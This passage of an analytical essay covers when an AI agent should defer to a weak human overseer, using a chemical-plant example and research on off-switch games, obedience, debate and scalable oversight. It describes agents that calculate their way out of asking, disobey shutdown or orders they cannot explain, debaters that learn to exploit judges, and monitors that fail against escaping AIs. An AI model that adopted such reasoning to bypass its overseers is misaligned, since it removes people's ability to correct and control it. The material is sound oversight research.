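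If she always approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. If the robot gives some probability to both, waiting is strictly better. The philosopher Sven Neth retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob estimates that the value of an expensive hotel to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

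The result depends on her judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. To allow for mistakes, they let the human approve an action with a probability π that rises smoothly with U. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

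Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how sharply her approval responds to what the action is worth. They describe |μ| · P(C) as what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The other term is what it gains because her choice tracks U. The veto formula similarly separates random blocking from judgment, but here the robot does the calculation using its own beliefs.

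Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when the robot waits. If β measures how erratic the human is, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 10, with a standard deviation of 10. It waits only if β is at most 5, and a human at that limit would approve an action worth −5 about 27 percent of the time. If the robot learns more and its standard deviation falls to 5, it waits only if β is at most 1.25. A human at that limit would approve the same bad action less than 2 percent of the time. So as the robot becomes more confident, it waits only for a more reliable overseer, and an overseer is likely to be less reliable on a strange night shift.

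A developer could deliberately keep the robot uncertain, but it would be less useful because it would fail to act on what it knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

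### Obeying a human who makes mistakes

An agent that knows its overseer makes mistakes might do better by working out what she wants than by following her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence about the human's preferences. The second robot does better if its model of the human is correct and she isn't perfectly rational. Its long-run advantage is greatest when her orders are worst, although it then takes longer to learn from them. In the limit, it obeys her only when her order is the best action.

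This seems to support leaving strange cases to the agent, but the result reverses if the agent's model leaves out something the engineer cares about. Suppose the plant agent thinks she cares only about yield and energy, and she orders it to run the reactor cooler because the hot process makes the town smell. The agent's model can't explain the order, so the agent concludes that she has made a mistake and keeps the reactor hot. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage, since they made the robot more obedient and it still outperformed one that obeyed blindly.

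Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period and check whether its model of what the overseer wants could explain her orders. If too many orders are inexplicable, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now developers should make them err on the side of obedience. An overseer's poor record is therefore weak grounds for ignoring her if the agent judged that record by its own model of what she wants.

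### Why uncertainty may not be enough

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of error can remove the incentive to ask. Suppose Rob is now 90 percent confident that Alice wants the hotel, with its value spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are perfect. If her answer misleads him with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob books without asking.

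Rob's calculation is the veto formula with p = 0.1, H = 5, B = 45, s = 1 − ε, f = ε and c = 0. The problem is that he uses his own estimate of p. Suppose the plant's developer estimates p at 0.044 and H at 300, so the weaker engineer's veto gains 3.10. An agent that estimates p at 0.001 calculates that the same veto loses 4.8, so it prefers to act alone. The developer most wants a veto over an agent that is confidently wrong, but such an agent calculates the least benefit from one.

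Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an unreliable Alice if his initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare developers from having to write down human preferences correctly, and now they have to get those initial beliefs right, which may be just as hard. Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning, since an agent can value the engineer's opinion without giving her a veto. Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself, but at an error rate of 2 percent he would book regardless of what she said.

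The argument that an agent should listen to an overseer because free information never hurts can fail, since it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, and that some agents designed to give extra weight to the worst case will sometimes refuse information because it might mislead them.

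A better-informed agent may have reason not to wait even if the human makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a human who wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is old or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following value in each:

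| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the overseer does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. If the AI also asked about the old code, she would block a useful action on version 1.0 and approve a useless one on version 2.0.

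Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer to the human if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. They also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, because it changes how decisions are best divided between them. So when a plant's AI agent has more sensors than the engineer, shared goals and uncertainty don't guarantee that the engineer gets a veto.

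The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an agent can also resolve its uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. As long as it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to listen to them. But it can find out that they like red and make red paperclips instead of letting them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this limit, since in their game the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.

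Russell replied that the example works only if the AI starts out certain that people want paperclips of some colour, and that a sensible design would never rule out their true preferences. He thought that if the AI's final goal differed from people's by only 0.1 percent, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people can now state would settle on something far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If it could, the engineer's veto would work only until the agent had learned what it wanted from her.

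*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay, finds that the off-switch result also fails when the game has many rounds or when asking takes effort. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. In the first round it proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot concludes that this action is bad but stays on to propose the other, so it disobeys the shutdown order while respecting the veto. The essay argues that such failures may be fairly mild, since the robot typically waits or turns cautious and is unlikely to do what the human has just rejected. A commenter doubted that approval of small steps would be safe, because people may not understand their combined effect.

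Developers can also make deference a goal in itself. In *The Oversight Game*, the agent defers because of the rewards it has learned from, and doesn't have to be uncertain about what the human wants. Nayebi gives an agent five goals, with deference weighted most heavily, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting without permission scores −1, and Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the other goals can outweigh that loss. In the one-round version, the agent waits no matter how unreliable the human is.

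That answers Neth's objection about misleading answers, but only by giving up the claim that deference is in the human's interest. Whether deference is in the human's interest again depends on p, s, f and what happens after a block. The agent must also still have the goals after training. Nayebi's results allow for small errors in learning them, but he relies on ordinary machine learning to keep the errors small.

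Other results suggest caution about any simple solution. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that would each wait alone may not wait as a group if the combined effect of their actions differs from the sum of the separate effects. A plant with one agent running the reactor and another running the cooling could face this problem even if both agents had passed every test separately.

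### Legitimacy, accountability and the record

Some reasons to ask a human would remain even if she never improved a decision. Suppose the agent is better than any engineer at deciding when to vent gas over the town. The people whose eyes will sting may still object to a machine making that decision. They can question a plant manager at a public meeting, take her to court or press a regulator to remove her. Her decision can be legitimate, meaning she had the right to make it, even if the agent's would have been more accurate. Legitimacy matters in the same way for other questions of value.

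This reason does not apply to every decision an agent might refer. Few people care who decides whether a sensor is faulty, provided the decision is right. The night engineer's authority to represent the town comes from the law, the company and whatever the town has agreed to, not just from her being human. That authority means little if she can't realistically refuse.

Accountability requires a named person who can explain the decision and answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that European data protection law and the EU's AI Act both rely on human oversight as a safeguard. It says overseers need to know they may override the system, have the training and information to do so, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. Without those conditions, a company could ask the engineer to approve actions she can't judge and blame her when one goes wrong.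 The company would look more accountable because she had signed off, but no one would have more control.

A referral also leaves a record of what the agent proposed, what it told the overseer, what she answered and when. Investigators can use this record after an accident even if her answer was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that overseers give reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, which would help show whether they thought about a proposal before approving it.

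The record is less useful for measuring how well she judges. Suppose the weaker overseer reviews 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful. She approves 596, and eight of those cause harm, which the plant's staff will notice. She blocks the other 404, including 392 good ones, but since nobody carried them out, nobody can tell from the record alone which were good.

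## Improving what the overseer receives and how the answer is used

Premise 3 is that the engineer's answer replaces the agent's. In the example of 1,000 decisions, this causes the entire loss of 15 correct decisions. But a developer can keep asking the engineer without discarding what the agent knows.

### Combining the two answers

*To Ask or Not to Ask* shows how much information a handover can waste, using an example in which the machine and the expert see different information. A case has four possible right answers, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. At the plant, the agent might know from its instruments whether gas is building up, while the engineer knows from looking outside whether the vent line is clear.

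| | Vent line clear | Vent line blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gas building up | Open the vent | Dump the batch |
| No gas | Carry on | Stop the feed and clear the line |

The agent knows only the correct row and the engineer only the correct column, so whichever of them decides has to guess between two actions and is right half the time. Even someone who always picked the correct guess when there was one would reach only 75 percent, because both guess wrong in a quarter of cases. A program that receives both the row and the column gets every case right.

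The comparison rule, which refers a case when the engineer is more accurate than the agent, would never consult her here, because their accuracies are equal. Let g(x) be the accuracy of a prediction that uses her input together with the agent's information, and a(x) the agent's accuracy alone. The best rule is then

ask if g(x) − a(x) > τ

where the threshold τ depends on how many questions the plant can afford. Here the difference is 0.5 in every case. Under this rule, an overseer can be less accurate than the agent and still be worth asking, as long as her input improves the final answer.

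The overseer's verdict alone often won't improve the agent's decision. Suppose the agent is right on 70 percent of strange pressure readings, the engineer overseeing it is right on 55 percent, and their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, the agent is more likely to be right, so a program that chooses between their verdicts should always follow the agent. This avoids the 15 extra errors per hundred readings that would result from handing the decision to the engineer, but it makes no use of her verdict. Now suppose that on one night in nine she can hear what is happening in the vessel and is right 95 percent of the time, while on other nights she guesses and is right half the time. Her average is still 55 percent. If she also reports whether she can hear what is happening, the program can follow her on the nights she can and the agent on the rest, and it will be right about 73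 percent of the time.

The X-ray experiment in *To Ask or Not to Ask* fits this pattern. At least three physicians had read each of about 4,400 chest X-rays for four conditions. When the program received only a simulated physician's verdict of healthy or not, combining that verdict with its own prediction did no better than handing the case over. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy improved by up to about 5 percent. Some of that gain may come from pooling several physicians, since the simulated verdict represented only one. The combination beat both the physician and the machine only when the program asked about at least 95 percent of the images, so it saved the physicians very little work.

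Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask people about selected parts of a case. A language model rated ten aspects of about 3,400 papers submitted to a conference. A selection rule chose which aspects to put to human reviewers, and a program predicted the final review score from both sets of ratings. With 20 to 30 percent of the human ratings, its predictions were about as good as with all of them. In the simplest linear case, asking about one aspect lowers the expected squared error by

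θ² · v

where θ is how much the predicted score changes with the human rating, and v is the variance that remains in that rating once the program has the AI's ratings. By this measure, the agent should ask the engineer whether the vent line is clear if the answer matters a great deal and the agent can't predict it. It need not ask her what to do. But Tan and colleagues treat human ratings as the truth, so their results don't show how the method performs with a weak overseer.

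Combining answers has two limits. The program has to weight each source, and for a new kind of reading it has no record on which to base the weights. If the agent itself combines the answers, the engineer's refusal becomes one more piece of evidence, and an agent with the wrong goals could decide that other evidence outweighs it. A developer could have a separate program combine the estimates of fact and still let the engineer veto the action.

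### Helping the overseer judge

Another remedy is to improve the engineer's own judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini model had written for users. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual online participants and 80.6 percent for their majority vote.

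The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, which would go to people under a confidence rule. The majority vote scored 71.3 percent on these and the AI 60.5 percent. People did worse than usual, as expected from premise 2, but beat the AI by almost 11 points. The referred sentences made up about 15 percent of the total, so referral raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on.

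Next, they showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table gives the percentage of referred sentences that individual participants judged correctly.

| What participants saw | All referred sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

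The 45 percent follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 percent. Only the search results with quotations raised accuracy significantly compared with no help. They helped when the AI was right and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong. The AI's verdict helped more when it was right but misled people when it was wrong, much as the suggestions from GPT-5-mini did. For the plant, this suggests sending the engineer the pressure records and the relevant pages of the manual, and withholding the agent's conclusion until she has formed her own.

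Dividing the work this way is also safer than giving the overseer only the fragments the agent finds hard, which hid the manipulation in the gardening conversation. The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims and finds quotations about each, but the person still sees and judges the whole sentence.

In a further round, the majority answer among people who saw search results and quotations was correct for 84.5 percent of the referred sentences, which brought the combined system to 91.3 percent. Jain and colleagues say practice may explain part of this, since people could take part in more than one round. In a later round, people from the same pool, which was more practised by then, scored 82.7 percent on all sentences without help, up from 75.1. The search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the referred sentences, and adding the AI's verdicts and confidence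 reduced it. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether the help is useful as overseers improve.

Debate gives the overseer two opposing arguments. One AI system argues that gas is building up, another argues that the sensor has failed, and the engineer decides between them. The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. When Jain and colleagues showed participants opposing fact-checks, the participants scored 64.9 percent, no better than without help. The AI didn't mislead them when it was wrong, but it didn't help them when it was right either. The researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides, and participants may have ignored the fact-checks because there was so much text.

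In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people judged more accurately after reading a debate between two AIs. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and about half the participants began with a false belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Individual judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 percent after. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy is still not far above chance, and would be a poor basis for a safety-critical decision.

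Debate also helps only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model gave an answer and another criticised or endorsed it. This improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. These differences may explain the results, but five pairs are too few to confirm it.

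Where the critic helped, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. An overseer with a veto needs this kind of improvement, because it lets her block more harmful proposals without blocking more good ones. If 2 percent of proposals are harmful and each would do 1,000 units of harm, blocking another 8 percent of the harmful ones prevents an average of 1.6 units of harm per proposal. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the engineer may need only one independent critique, which is quicker to read than a debate.

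### Asking before the situation becomes strange

The agent can also ask earlier, while the engineer can still judge the case. In the earlier example, an agent moved a reactor in forty small steps to a state that no human had created, and the engineer's usual response then burst the vessel. Suppose her accuracy is 95 percent where people have run the reactor before, and falls by one percentage point with each step. At step forty she is right 55 percent of the time, but at step ten she would be right 85 percent of the time and could simply undo the ten steps.

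A developer could do this by lowering the threshold of the novelty rule, or by having engineers set limits in advance on how far the agent may move each setting without permission. The engineer would then get more questions, most of them about departures that would have proved harmless. If one departure in 50 becomes dangerous, she answers 50 early questions to prevent one late one. At five minutes each, that is about four hours of work, which costs little compared with a vessel. But approving 49 harmless departures could also make her more likely to approve the dangerous one.

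Asking the engineer early also changes the question she has to answer. Step ten may be safe in itself, but the steps after it may lead somewhere dangerous. To judge that, she needs to see the agent's plan, and an agent that improves the yield a little at a time may not have one. She can still keep the agent within the range that people have tested, but then the plant gives up whatever the agent would have discovered outside it.

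The evidence for asking the overseer early is indirect. The operators Bainbridge described came in before their shifts to get a feel for the process, which suggests that knowing a process's recent history helps. Fact-checking experiments can't test the idea, because participants receive each sentence complete. Early referral also doesn't help when a seal fails without warning.

### Adding randomly chosen cases

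To choose between these remedies, the plant has to measure the engineer's accuracy. It can measure her accuracy under the present referral rule from the referred cases alone, if it learns their outcomes. But those cases don't tell the plant how accurate she would be on the ones the agent keeps, so they give a biased estimate of her overall accuracy and no basis for deciding whether the agent refers the right cases. Jain and colleagues could find a good threshold because people had first judged all 1,918 sentences.

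A plant can get similar information from a sample. Suppose the agent refers all 100 novel decisions, plus each of the 900 routine ones with a probability of 5 percent. On average the engineer sees 145 cases and gets about 98 right, or 67 percent. To estimate her accuracy over all decisions, the plant has to count each correct answer in inverse proportion to the chance that the agent would refer that case:

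estimated accuracy = (1/N) · Σ (correct / π)

N is the number of decisions, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the sum runs over the referred cases, and π is each case's chance of referral. She gets about 43 of the 45 routine cases right, and each counts as 20. Her 55 correct answers on novel cases count once each, so the estimate is 91 percent, which is her true average. If the agent never referred a routine decision, π would be zero for those cases, and no weighting could recover the missing information.

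The plant should also store the agent's own answer before the engineer gives hers, so that it can compare the two on the referred cases.

Random cases also give the engineer practice. Results from Jain and colleagues' later participants suggest that practice can help considerably, but those participants judged many sentences in a short time, and an engineer might get one random case a day. Routine cases would keep her familiar with the reactor but wouldn't teach her about faults that nobody has seen.

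Random cases also change what she can infer from being asked. In the earlier example, the agent referred 13 pressure anomalies, of which five were sensor faults and eight were gas, so her best guess was "gas". If it also referred a random 5 percent of the 87 anomalies it could handle, she would see about nine sensor faults and eight cases of gas. "Sensor fault" would become the better guess, and she would miss the dangerous cases. Telling her beforehand which questions are random would restore the inference, but she might take less care over those. The plant could instead record her first answer, then tell her whether the agent was unsure and let her revise it. It would use the first answer to measure her judgment and the revised one to decide the case.

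### Pausing when nobody can judge

When the agent is unsure, the engineer is guessing, and no sampled past case resembles the current one, the agent can take a step that keeps both possibilities open. For example, it might stop the feed and cool the reactor until the day shift can test the pressure sensor.

Suppose pausing to test for gas costs $20,000 in lost production, the batch is worth $250,000, and there is a 20 percent chance that gas is building up. Dumping the batch at once costs $250,000. Pausing costs $20,000, plus the batch if the test reveals gas, which averages $70,000. The pause therefore saves $180,000 on average, as long as it is safe. If a burst would cost $500 million, a pause that added a 0.036 percent chance of one would wipe out the saving.

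Deciding whether a pause is that safe can be as hard as the original question. For example, cooling might thicken the mixture and trap the gas. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing holding steps in advance and testing them on many kinds of fault, so the agent doesn't have to invent one at night. There may be no safe holding step for an aircraft that has lost its speed readings, or for a vessel that will burst within a minute.

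Pausing temporarily blocks everything, which can be better than relying on a weak overseer's judgment when the stakes are very high. The difficulty is knowing when to pause. The engineer needs to be able to answer "I can't tell" without being blamed for the lost production, and her confidence has to track her accuracy. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were right 61 percent of the time overall, and 75 percent of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A plant could act on answers that confident and pause on the rest. But only 28 percent of judgments reached that level, so at those rates the plant would pause in almost three-quarters of cases, and one in four of the answers it acted on would still be wrong.

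### Judging in training and judging during the night shift

Many of these remedies are easier to apply during training, when nothing is at stake yet, than at night, when one engineer has perhaps ten minutes to assess one reading. In training, a developer can simulate a hundred versions of the strange pressure reading, give each one to several engineers, let them read critiques, and return to the cases on which they disagree. The developer also chooses the cases, so the agent's uncertainty doesn't have to determine what the engineers see.

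Having several judges helps if each is right more often than not. If five engineers are each right 55 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 59 percent of the time. If they share a misconception and are each right only 45 percent of the time, their majority is right 41 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues found that group votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8 percent of the time before a debate and 65.3 percent afterwards, the best result of any arrangement they tried with people. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate brought no further improvement.

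A wrong answer at night leads to one wrong action, possibly a fatal one. In training, by contrast, scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but the agent learns any mistake that its judges make consistently. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Training also gives an AI many chances to discover what fools its judges. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

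Above all, engineers can't review a fault that nobody has imagined. They can train the agent to recognise unfamiliar readings, ask early and use a tested holding step. These habits may carry over to faults outside the training set, but engineers can't be sure until such a fault occurs. Referral at least shows a person the actual case, and she may notice that foam has filled the vent line even if no simulation included foam. But she can help only at that moment, with whatever skill and information she then has. If the plant survives the fault, engineers can use her answer to train the agent afterwards.

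### Oversight as the gap in capability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how an overseer's chances of success change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. In Mafia, the overseers have to find a hidden killer; in Debate, a judge has to choose the true answer; in Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for sabotage in a program; and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

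They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so an opponent 400 points ahead wins ten times out of eleven. They then fitted lines showing how a model's rating in each game rises with its general capability. Both matter, because some games favour the overseer. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the attackers more, though mainly because their sabotaged programs more often worked as intended, and not because the sabotage was harder to spot.

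A weak overseer can also work through intermediaries, overseeing a slightly stronger system that oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the oversight game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides have equal general capability, each point of general capability adds one point to a side's skill at the game, and the system to be overseen is 800 points more capable than the overseer. Direct oversight would succeed 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step would succeed 76 percent of the time and the whole chain 33 percent of the time. Developers would have to build the chain before the agent starts work.

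Even with the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated that at a gap of 400 points in general capability, oversight would succeed 13.5 percent of the time in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The figure for Debate was 51.7 percent, but a judge choosing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. These estimates are extrapolated from games between AI models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had instructed models to deceive, so the estimates don't predict how often an engineer would catch a harmful proposal. But they suggest that oversight that works with today's agent may fail with a much stronger one.

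Newer experiments complicate this picture. Carro and colleagues think the capability gap in their study was larger for human judges than for the leading AI judges, yet debate helped people and had mixed effects on the AI models. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was clearly better than the judge. A wider gap makes the agent harder to oversee, but it can also make an AI assistant more useful to the overseer if the assistant is honest and she can check what it tells her.

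### Cases on which the help fails

Help from an AI is likely to be weakest on the cases the agent refers, particularly if the same model both refers the cases and provides the help. The next table uses the fact-checking results to estimate how much this matters. It calculates people's overall accuracy at three levels of AI accuracy, based on how accurate they were when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It assumes that those two rates stay the same as the mix of cases changes.

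| AI's accuracy | No help | Search results and quotations | The same, plus reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 88% (all sentences) | 70% | 77% | 81% |
| 60.5% (referred sentences) | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| 40% (a harder set) | 65% | 70% | 61% |

A developer who tested the three options on ordinary sentences would choose to show everything, including the verdicts. On the referred sentences, showing everything is worse than showing only the quotations, and on a harder set it would be worse than giving no help. Jain and colleagues also found that some forms of help worked better than the quotations where the AI was more confident. The developer would be repeating the mistake of Akerlof's car buyer, this time by judging the help by its average quality.

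Search results and quotations are more reliable because they let people reach a conclusion the AI missed, but they help only if someone has written about the subject. For a pressure pattern that has never occurred before, a search may find nothing relevant, and two debaters working from the same faulty sensor may both argue well for the wrong answer. The engineer then needs information from outside the agent's instruments, such as a second gauge or a look at the vessel. A referral rule should therefore use her accuracy on similar cases, measured with the help she will actually have. When that accuracy hasn't been measured and she has no independent information, the tested holding step is the better choice if the reactor has one.
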